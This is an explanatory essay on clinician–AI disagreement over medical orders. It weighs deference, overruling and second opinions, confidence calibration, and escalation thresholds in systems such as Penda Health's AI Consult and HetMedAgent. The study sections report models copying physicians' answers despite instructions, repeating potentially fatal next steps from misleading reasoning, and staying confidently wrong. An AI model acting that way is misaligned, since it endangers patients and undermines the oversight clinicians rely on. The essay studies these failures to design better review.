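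Bjerring and Busch warn that a clinician who defers to the AI system will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. A defender of deference can instead claim only that the clinician should accept the AI system's estimates of risk and let the patient weigh them. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it no longer requires Dr Parker to order the full dose.

### Overruling: the accountable person decides

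The argument for overruling starts from responsibility instead of accuracy:

1. Someone must answer for every order, which means explaining it to the patient and accepting blame if it was careless.
2. A clinician can answer for an order, and an AI system can't.
3. It is fair to hold people responsible only for decisions they control.
4. Therefore the clinician must have the final say.

Many professional and legal texts take this position. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for a person who can override the system. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, answers the JAMA essay by saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". Some developers agree, at least in public. Google DeepMind describes its planned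 medical agents as working under a physician's clinical authority.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue that a physician must still make a diagnosis even when an AI system is accurate, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. They reject treating AI systems the way societies treat some medicines. Societies accept that these medicines will harm a few patients, and often compensate those patients without blaming a doctor. This practice might suggest that not every order needs a person who answers for it, but compensation also leaves the patient without an explanation of why the doctor chose the drug.

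Clinicians can't always explain themselves either. Pozzi and colleagues value the "gut feeling" that clinicians develop over years of patient care, which is by nature hard to put into words. If an AI system explains its decision more fully than the doctor does, the contrast between them in explaining decisions looks weaker. But answering for an order involves more than explaining it, since a doctor can also apologise, submit to an inquiry and lose a licence.

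Giving clinicians the final say because they are responsible for a decision does not ensure that they decide well. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this with the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where a person overruled a computerised safety system in 2015 and five people suffered serious injuries. They also criticise guidelines that tell clinicians to overrule an AI system "when necessary" without defining when that is. A clinician could follow such a guideline and still reject good advice out of a dislike of algorithms.

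Supporters of human control can reply that it was never meant to allow arbitrary choices. Pozzi and colleagues discuss one account on which a person should override a system when its decision does not reflect the moral reasons that matter to the people it affects. On this account, Dr Parker could reject the full dose because the recommendation does not reflect the patient's fear of bleeding, but not merely because it came from software.

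The argument from responsibility is about who should make the decision, and the argument from accuracy is about what that person should believe, so overruling and deference conflict less than they seem to. A hospital could give Dr Parker the final say and still expect her to follow a system with a better record unless she can give a reason not to.

This also weakens Pozzi and colleagues' objection that overruling leaves no room for compromise. They suggest that PE-TER's advice might lead Dr Parker to choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She could still do that if she had the final say. Their objection applies to clinicians who treat having the final say as a choice between accepting and dismissing the recommendation, and they acknowledge that some accounts of human control avoid this mistake.

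### Second opinion: the rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel want to use AI systems widely without letting them settle disputes. Under their "rule of disagreement", the physician makes a diagnosis and an AI system checks it. The physician may proceed if the system confirms the diagnosis, but another physician must give an opinion if the system contradicts it. The rule concerns diagnoses, but Pozzi and colleagues think it can extend to treatment, and so to medical orders.

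The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. When a qualified second opinion contradicts the physician's view, the physician must justify the final decision. When it agrees, no further justification is necessary.
2. Two physicians can meet this demand by exchanging reasons, and they can share responsibility for the result.
3. An AI system can't exchange reasons or bear responsibility.
4. Therefore a disagreement with an AI system requires another physician.

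Kempt and Nagel draw on the philosophy of peer disagreement. Two physicians with similar training and the same evidence are peers, so each has reason to become less confident when the other disagrees. They can then compare how they weighed the evidence. A physician can present the same arguments to an AI system as to a colleague, but Kempt and Nagel believe it will respond only to data.

Kempt and Nagel use an analogy to explain why they don't think an AI system's good track record is enough reason to follow it. A physician asks an excellent colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague sends a conflicting diagnosis but dies before explaining it. Kempt and Nagel say the physician could not simply adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. In their view, following an accurate AI system would likewise decide the dispute in favour of one side without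 resolving it. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because the colleague's diagnosis is evidence even without an explanation, and a sensible physician would at least order another test after receiving it.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement between a physician and an AI system needs justification, as well as disagreement. The two can reach the same answer by coincidence or for incompatible reasons, so a physician has to justify treating the system's agreement as confirmation. If a disagreement requires consulting another physician because the system can't explain its answer, they argue, an agreement must require it too. Diagnosis would then take longer than before, instead of less time as promised.

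Agreement doesn't prove that an order is correct, but agreements and disagreements need not get the same review. In the previous section's example with shared errors, the clinician was wrong in 20 of 90 disagreements (22%) and 30 of 910 agreements (3%), so a reviewer would find an error about seven times as often in the disagreements. Most of the clinician's errors were still among the agreements, so a hospital that adopted the rule would also need the sample reviews described in that section.

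Another criticism is that physicians exchange few reasons in many second opinions. A doctor may send a scan to a specialist, receive a two-line report and act on it because the specialist is usually right. If that is acceptable, a lack of reasons can't by itself disqualify an AI system. Kempt and Nagel can reply that the doctor could telephone the specialist and ask why, and that the specialist remains answerable for the report. They would then keep the point about responsibility but concede that doctors often rely on a track record.

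The claim that AI systems can't respond to reasons is partly out of date. Kempt and Nagel were writing about systems that explained their results mainly through statistical summaries, such as which features of an image had most influenced the result. Current language models give arguments and revise their answers when a clinician objects. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) challenged models over several turns on difficult published cases. Some models changed their answers easily and others hardly at all, but even models that were otherwise resilient remained vulnerable to misleading arguments. A model can therefore take part in an argument, but persuading it doesn't show that the clinician's diagnosis is right.

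The rule also leaves practical details open. Kempt and Nagel say at one point that a human opinion is necessary when the AI system's view deviates "too far" from the physician's, but they set no limit. For an order, the hospital would have to decide whether a 10% difference in dose counts as too far. It is also unclear whether the new opinion binds anyone. In their paper, the physician in charge makes the final diagnosis, but in a shorter version of the argument, the additional physician breaks a tie.

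The rule can save work where a second human opinion is already routine. Kempt and Nagel note that in German breast cancer screening, a further expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis. If an AI system replaced that check and disagreed in 14% of cases, the screening programme would need 86% fewer second human opinions. Most medical orders never receive a second physician's opinion, so applying the rule to them only adds work. The order checker in the previous section flagged 585 of 10,000 orders. At that rate, the Singapore hospital group that handles almost 6,600 orders a day would need nearly 390 extra opinions each day.

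Pozzi and colleagues raise two objections to asking another physician in the pulmonary embolism case. It could delay treatment that works only if it is prompt, and the new physician might propose yet another treatment. Delay is less of a worry here than it would be for a patient in shock, because this patient is stable and Dr Parker already intends to monitor them. A later section weighs the risks of waiting. The second objection is more serious, because if the new physician recommends a short course of anticoagulants, there are three opinions and no majority.

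### How the approaches compare on accuracy

A simple calculation shows when each approach would produce the most correct orders. Assume a yes-or-no question, two physicians who are each right with probability c, an AI system that is right with probability a, and independent errors. The second physician decides whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. The final order is right if both physicians are right, or if exactly one of them is right and the AI system is too:

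c² + 2c(1 − c)a

| Accuracy of each physician | Accuracy of the AI system | First physician always prevails | AI system always prevails | Second physician settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 80% | 98% | 80% | 98% | 95.4% |

Under these assumptions, asking a second physician always gives better results than leaving the decision to the first, provided that the AI system is right more than half the time. It also gives better results than deferring to the AI system, unless the system's accuracy exceeds c² / (c² + (1 − c)²), where c is the physicians' accuracy. That threshold is 94% for physicians who are right 80% of the time and 99.7% for physicians who are right 95% of the time.

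These numbers overstate the benefit of a second opinion, because two physicians from the same department may share habits and blind spots, and the second may read the first one's notes before deciding. If the second always agreed with the first, the review would achieve nothing. The calculation also leaves out the physician's time, the patient's wait and orders with more than two options. It does show that a hospital can benefit from a second physician even if its physicians are no better than its AI system.

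### Who should answer first

The rule of disagreement assumes that the physician commits to an answer before seeing the AI system's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will instead work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to their own. They suggest preventing this through professional ethics or software that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

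Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both sequences in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI system's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered alone, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then revised or kept them. The system also compared the two analyses. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

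Physicians scored 85% when the AI system went first and 82% when it went second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap smaller than about 10 percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a medical order, the group that saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference with a plausible range of 1.1% to 16%. The trial therefore does not support the idea that making the physician go first improves decisions, and it offers some evidence against it.

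Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. The 75% came from the initial answers of the group that consulted the AI system second, so that group may have improved partly by reconsidering the case. After seeing the AI analysis, these physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI system alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on how the score was calculated, and neither figure differed significantly from the scores of physicians who used it.

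The researchers also found that the AI system copied the physicians, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had initially proposed in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

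Lopez and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They gave 21 configurations of eight models the details of 61 published cases, with or without a clinician's reasoning. Sound reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could repeat the diagnosis from the clinician's list. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points.

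The models also repeated harmful next steps that the misleading clinician had proposed. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for such steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

The rule of disagreement has a serious problem if the AI system sees the physician's answer, because the system will then disagree less often and will sometimes agree only because of what it saw. The rule would then let the physician proceed in the cases where an independent check might have caught a mistake. Software that waits for the physician's diagnosis, as Kempt and Nagel suggest, could make this worse if it reads the diagnosis before forming its own.

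A better arrangement would have the physician and the AI system answer separately, and reveal their answers only once both were final. Neither group in the trial worked this way, so its effect on decisions remains untested. It would also be hard to do in a hospital, where the patient's record usually contains the doctor's suspicions long before anyone signs an order. The software would have to withhold those notes from the AI system, along with any useful observations in them.

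### Disagreements that authority should not settle

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three approaches mistakenly assume that someone's authority should settle the matter. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's opinion gives others a reason to disregard their other evidence. Neither Dr Parker nor PE-TER deserves that status. The AI system's recommendation is one piece of evidence to combine with the scan, the patient's condition and the patient's account.

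A disagreement can instead prompt the clinician to pause, collect more evidence, repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to another specialist. The abstract of a Columbia University talk, *Understanding the Clinician–AI Collaboration*, similarly describes such disagreements as inevitable and revealing, and treats the question of who is right as only one of those they raise.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every type of disagreement would be undesirable. They argue persuasively that the reasons for disputes vary too much for one party always to prevail. But the patient is receiving some form of care even while the experts deliberate. If nobody settles the dispute over the small clot, the patient goes without anticoagulants, which is Dr Parker's plan. Leaving a disagreement open therefore favours whichever side wants to do nothing. A compromise can also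 be wrong, because a short course of anticoagulants could cause a bleed and still fail to prevent the next clot.

A hospital can accept much of Pozzi and Jongsma's argument and still have a procedure that specifies whom Dr Parker should call, how soon, and what happens to the patient in the meantime, without deciding in advance that the physician or the software is right. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. There is a strong reason to do so in this case, because both options are medically defensible and the choice depends partly on whether this patient fears another clot more than another bleed.

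## Using the AI system's confidence to decide how far to escalate

If a hospital wants Dr Parker to call someone when she disagrees with PE-TER, it must decide which disagreements are worth a call. Most of the order checker's flags in the earlier calculation were false alarms, and senior doctors can't review them all. The hospital could sort disagreements by the AI system's confidence, by the harm a mistake could do, or by both.

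### What a confidence figure means

An AI system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort recommendations into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of recommendations in its band. Suppose a system gives 95% confidence to 800 recommendations, of which 720 (90%) are right, and 70% confidence to 200, of which 140 (70%) are right. The gap is 5 percentage points in the larger band and zero in the smaller one, so the expected calibration error is 4 percentage points, or 0.04.

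A well-calibrated confidence figure isn't necessarily useful. A system that gives 90% confidence to every order, and is right on 90% of them, has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which orders to review. To be useful, the confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes two language models that were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Adjusting a single parameter that softens all of a model's probabilities together removed most of the calibration error, but setting aside the low-confidence answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

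Developers can ask a language model to state its confidence, or they can calculate it from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gave to the words or symbols in its answer. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which used 2,487 American exam questions, token probabilities were generally better calibrated than stated confidence. Both methods can fail if the patient's record is wrong, because the model's confidence is based on that record.

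When confidence is too low, a system can abstain and leave the case to a person. The right next step for that person depends on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as an absent test result or too few similar patients in the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the system has, because similar cases can have different outcomes.

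*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) describes a hypothetical 65-year-old with diabetes who arrives at hospital mildly confused. The patient's glucose monitor readings and a set of blood tests are missing, so the AI system requests them and abstains from recommending treatment. Once the data arrive, the system still can't predict exactly how the patient's blood sugar will respond to a dose of insulin, because patients respond differently. Further tests would not reduce this uncertainty, so the system stops suggesting them.

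In the warfarin case, the uncertainty about which infection the antibiotic is treating is epistemic, and one question to the doctor can remove it. The uncertainty about whether a carefully monitored patient will bleed is partly aleatoric. A committee could help weigh that risk, but it could not predict the outcome for this patient much better than the doctor.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold is a preset value of confidence or risk at which the procedure moves to another step. To choose one, a hospital needs past recommendations that experts have marked right or wrong. Suppose it has 1,000, of which 100 are wrong, and the system is well calibrated. These invented figures show what would happen at different cut-offs if reviewers caught every error they were sent:

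| Review orders with confidence below | Orders reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 80% | 150 | 55 | 45 | 95 |
| 90% | 300 | 75 | 25 | 225 |
| 95% | 500 | 90 | 10 | 410 |
| Review every order | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Plotted as errors caught against orders reviewed, these points form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The first 50 reviews catch 25 errors, and the last 500 catch only 10. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the graph would be a straight line, and 300 reviews would catch about 30 errors instead of 75. The height of the curve above that line is the number of extra errors caught by using confidence to choose which orders to review.

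The best point on the curve depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review. Let M be the cost of missing an error, U the cost of an unnecessary review, and q the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A review is worthwhile when qM is greater than (1 − q)U, which means when:

q > U / (U + M)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as an unnecessary review, the hospital should review any recommendation with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, meaning any with confidence below 90%. In the table, counting each unnecessary review as 1 and each missed error as 9, the total harm is lowest at the 90% cut-off, at 450, compared with 500 at either 80% or 95%. If a missed error is only four times as bad, the best cut-off falls to 80%, and if it is 19 times as bad, it rises to 95%. A single cut-off for all orders would therefore be too strict for orders where an error would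 do minor harm, too lax for those where it would do grave harm, or both.

Doctors have long reasoned about treatment in a similar way. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) traces the idea to the threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer proposed in the 1970s. In that model, the decision to test or treat depends on the probability of disease, the accuracy of the test, the risks of the treatment and the consequences of withholding it.

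The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, a review would prevent half as much harm, and the 90% cut-off would fall to about 82%. The downside of an unnecessary review also includes the patient's wait, which a later section covers. Staffing may also limit the choice of cut-off. A pharmacy that can review only 150 of the 1,000 orders has to use the 80% cut-off, and its managers should know that 45 errors will go unreviewed.

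The formula is misleading if the system is overconfident. If recommendations with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 85% of the time, they pass a 90% cut-off even though 15% of them are wrong. The hospital can avoid this by using the error rates in its own records instead of the system's stated confidence. It could find that errors drop below 10% only when the system states at least 98% confidence, and set the cut-off there. This works only if the system is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

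### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from every one of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
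|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 on skin disease to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. A confidence cut-off that works in a dermatology clinic may therefore fail in other departments.

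A hospital needs to know how often an AI system's high-confidence answers are wrong, which calibration error can hide because it is an average. Boie and colleagues suggest that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions, but that doesn't follow. A model that states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.10 without ever being confident. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same error, even though it understates its accuracy.

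Small models tend to have less reliable confidence scores. In the token-probability study, the calibration error was under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o but over 40 for Phi-3-Mini, which can run on modest hardware. This matters to hospitals that run a small model on their own servers to keep patient data private. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested methods for improving calibration in two small models that answer questions about medical images. On questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' stated confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

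Results for the same model can also conflict. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* used real cases of hip impingement, in which the bones of the hip joint rub together. GPT-5's confidence rose with its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 was sometimes highly confident in wrong decisions and Gemini 2.5 Pro was only moderately confident even in correct ones. But in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5's reported confidence was not significantly correlated with its accuracy (−0.09). A hospital can't assume that a model calibrated on one task will be calibrated on another.

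A confidence threshold can miss most errors if the AI system is also confident in its wrong answers. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Pro got 32 of 237 nursing exam questions wrong, but rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 30 of those 32. A rule that sent answers rated below 8 to a person would have sent three answers and caught two errors. For GPT-4o, the same rule would have sent five answers and caught 4 of 71 errors.

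Most of these studies used exam questions, which have one correct answer among a few options, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. The figures are therefore poor estimates for a current system that checks orders, but they show why a hospital should measure its own system's calibration before relying on a confidence cut-off.

### Grading warnings by severity at Penda Health

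A hospital can also sort warnings by the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose an AI system is 99% sure that a note omits a detail of the patient's history, and 30% sure that a child's dose could be fatal. If only high-confidence warnings interrupted the clinician, the system would interrupt for the missing detail but not for the dose.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that grades its warnings mainly by severity. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. The tool runs in the background and checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning is a soft stop. It pops up for a safety-critical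 problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

The tool does not use a numerical confidence cut-off. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda set the warning levels through written instructions and examples for the underlying model, GPT-4o. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, trigger a red warning because later decisions depend on them. Early versions also showed red for gaps in the patient's history, but this happened so often that Penda relaxed the rule.

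Penda tested the tool over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

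The warnings had little effect until managers followed them up. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. For clinicians without access, the tool recorded the warnings but did not show them. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to coach clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. During the first month, before most of this work, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and not statistically significant.

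The final colour was a useful but rough guide to whether the physicians found an error:

| Type of error | Final warning red | Final warning yellow | Final warning green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

A third of the visits that ended green for treatment still contained a treatment error, and the colour made no clear difference for tests. The physicians' grades were also imprecise, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

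In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

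The two studies are consistent. Most primary care patients recover whether or not their treatment is ideal, so reducing documented errors may prevent few treatment failures. Clinicians with the tool wrote more appropriate treatment plans in the trial. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the researchers also added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool.

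An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate, at least to some extent, in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice justified in only 284. For clinicians with this level of training, the results support asking a second person to look at unresolved red warnings, but not letting the software enforce its advice, because the advice was unsafe or inappropriate in about 4% of cases.

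### A graded procedure

A hospital can base escalation on severity combined with the confidence of the clinician and the AI system. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler version for exercise advice in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*. Before launch, a service would decide which recommendations it can release with standard safeguards, which need a professional's confirmation, and which require escalation or referral. The researchers have not tested the proposal.

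The procedure below is also untested. It applies only to genuine disagreements about an order and uses five steps:

- **Note:** the software records the disagreement, and the order goes ahead.
- **Reason required:** the clinician writes a reason, and the order goes ahead.
- **Pharmacist:** a pharmacist reviews the order.
- **Senior clinician:** a senior clinician who did not write the order reviews it.
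- **Committee:** a small group considers the case while the patient receives an agreed interim treatment.

The third column uses the earlier formula for a yes-or-no question with independent errors. It assumes that the AI system has a 90% chance of being right when its confidence is high and a 60% chance when its confidence is low. For the clinician, it assumes 95% and 70%.

| AI confidence | Clinician confidence | Chance that the AI system is right | Minor harm | Serious but treatable harm | Death or permanent harm |
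|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 7% | Note | Reason required | Pharmacist |
| High | High | 32% | Reason required | Pharmacist | Senior clinician |
| High | Low | 79% | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Senior clinician |
| Low | Low | 39% | Pharmacist | Senior clinician | Committee |

Even a highly confident AI system is probably wrong when it contradicts a highly confident clinician, so the hospital should check the system's calibration on disputed orders as well as on all orders. When the clinician's confidence is low, the clinician isn't asked for a written reason, because an unsure clinician is unlikely to have a good one. If the order could cause death or permanent harm, at least a pharmacist reviews it, even if the AI system's confidence is very low.

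Clinicians would have to record their confidence before seeing the warning, or the warning would influence their rating. They might also learn to choose "high" to avoid a senior review. The hospital can detect this by checking how often each clinician's high-confidence orders turn out to be wrong.

Suppose a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin and has a simple urinary infection. The hospital rates orders by the harm that is likely enough to plan for, and classes this combination as serious but treatable. The combination can cause a fatal bleed, but many common drugs can kill in rare cases, so rating orders by the worst conceivable outcome would put most of them in the last column. The AI system is highly confident that the doctor should choose another antibiotic, and the doctor is highly confident in the original order. The order therefore goes to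 a pharmacist, who can suggest an alternative.

If the patient has Pneumocystis pneumonia, withholding the antibiotic could be fatal, so the dispute belongs in the last column. An AI system that looks only at the two drugs will be just as confident as before, and the order goes to a senior clinician. The patient with the more dangerous infection might then wait longer for the drug, perhaps for days, as one patient did in the Philadelphia trial. To prevent this, the procedure must let treatment start during the review, with close checks on the patient's clotting.

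A better system would read the diagnosis and recommend starting the antibiotic with those checks, so a doctor who already planned to do that would have nothing to escalate. If the record contains no diagnosis, the system should prompt for one before issuing a warning.

### HetMedAgent: a threshold that moves

A hospital could also let its threshold change with experience, as HetMedAgent does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*. One specialist model reads heart ultrasound reports, and another reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A language model combines their findings to predict, for example, whether a patient will be admitted to hospital within 180 days. Although the system makes predictions rather than orders, a hospital could adjust its threshold for disputes about orders in the same way.

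HetMedAgent gives each case an uncertainty score, the average of three numbers. The first is 1 minus the confidence of the more confident specialist model. The second measures how much the two specialists' findings differ, and the third measures how poorly the steps in the language model's reasoning fit together. A clinician reviews the case if the score is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5.

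After each review, the system updates the threshold, θ:

θ ← θ + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

Here m is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if the clinician approved it. An approval therefore raises the threshold by 0.001, so that fewer cases go to review, and a change lowers it by 0.001. Six invented cases show the effect:

| Case | Uncertainty score | What happens | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
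| 1 | 0.620 | Clinician approves | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.550 | Clinician approves | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.580 | Clinician changes the decision | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.530 | Clinician approves | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.501 | No review | 0.502 |
| 6 | 0.600 | Clinician changes the decision | 0.501 |

Case 5 would have gone to a clinician under the original threshold. Nobody reviewed it, so if the system's decision was wrong, the error did not change the threshold.

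Because the steps up and down are equal, the threshold tends to rise whenever clinicians approve more than half of the cases they review. If they correct 30 of 100 cases, it rises from 0.500 to 0.540, although most hospitals would be glad to catch 30 errors in 100 reviews. A hospital that considers a missed error nine times as bad as an unnecessary review could lower the threshold by 0.009 for each correction and still raise it by 0.001 for each approval. It would then tend to rise only if clinicians corrected fewer than one in ten cases. This is still a rough solution, because cases just above the threshold are probably less likely to contain errors than the average reviewed case.

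Careless approval is a greater danger. A clinician who approves 100 cases without reading them raises the threshold to 0.600, just as 100 correct decisions would. Clinicians then see fewer cases, and the cases they don't see can't lower the threshold. If the threshold rises above the score of every new case, reviews stop and it stays there, even if the clinicians have become more careful. A hospital could prevent this by setting a maximum threshold and sending clinicians a random sample of the cases below it.

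Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 613 past cases. The system sent 114 cases to review with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 97 with a moving one. They used the known correct answers in place of clinicians' decisions, so the test simulated a reviewer who never made a careless mistake. They also report that the gap in accuracy between unreviewed and reviewed cases widened. That suggests the reviewed cases were harder on average, but it doesn't show how many errors the system missed by sending 17 fewer cases to review.

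A single overconfident model can keep most cases away from a clinician, because the uncertainty score is an average of three parts. If one specialist model is 95% confident, its part is only 0.05. The part for disagreement between the two specialist models averaged about 0.28 in the tests. Even if it reached 0.50, the average would exceed the 0.5 threshold only if the reasoning score were above 0.95, meaning that the reasoning steps were almost unrelated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence figure measures the model's certainty about its wording, not whether the finding is clinically correct. They also note that the score ignores severity, and they suggest adjusting the threshold for it in future versions.

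### CURE-AI: when the AI system contradicts a protocol

Zikos and colleagues' proposed framework, CURE-AI, does take severity into account. It multiplies the system's uncertainty by the clinical risk of the decision and defers to a person if the result exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 20%. A decision with a risk score of 1 gives 0.2, so the system can proceed, while one with a risk score of 4 gives 0.8 and goes to a person. As in the cost formula above, a small chance of error justifies a review if the harm would be great enough.

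Zikos and colleagues want each hospital or unit to set its own limits. They also suggest a specialist could have a higher limit than a trainee, so fewer of the specialist's cases would trigger deferral. But seniority is an imperfect guide to accuracy, as the professors' mistaken rejections in the ear study showed.

A separate rule covers conflicts with mandatory protocols. When the AI system's recommendation differs from an active protocol, the software estimates a risk. If the risk exceeds a preset limit, the software stops automated decision-making and sends the conflict to a clinical supervisor, who can authorise a departure from the protocol. Otherwise, it hides the AI recommendation, and staff follow the protocol. Zikos and colleagues would run this rule in ordinary software with fixed logic, so that a language model could not bypass it, and would make the hospital's governance board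 responsible for keeping the rule up to date.

The rule is flawed because its formula and its explanation use different risks. According to the explanation, escalation is meant for cases where following the protocol might endanger the patient, but the formula triggers it when the AI system's own recommendation is risky. Suppose a protocol requires a standard dose that would be dangerous for a particular patient, and the AI system recommends a smaller, safer one. A supervisor would hear about the conflict if the software followed the explanation. Under the formula, the software would hide the safe recommendation, and the patient would get the dangerous dose.

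A hospital should follow the explanation and compare the two risks, escalating when the protocol appears more dangerous than the alternative by a set margin. Under this rule, if the AI system recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the patient with Pneumocystis pneumonia and the protocol forbade giving it with warfarin, the case would go to a supervisor. The hospital should also record every recommendation the software hides, because repeated conflicts may mean the protocol needs revision. CURE-AI is still a proposal, and Zikos and colleagues have illustrated it with one hypothetical patient but not tested it with clinicians or real records.

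### When the AI system is confident and wrong

A confidence threshold gives the least protection when the AI system is confident and wrong. In the 1,000 recommendations above, 10 of the 100 errors had confidence of 95% or more, although the system was well calibrated. A 95% cut-off would send none of those 10 to review.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measure the danger of confident errors as the share of all answers that are wrong but have confidence above a chosen level. They gave five language models 500 medical exam questions, then replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models repeatedly chose one of the remaining wrong answers with high confidence. An AI system might fail in the same way if the right treatment were missing from the hospital's list of standard orders.

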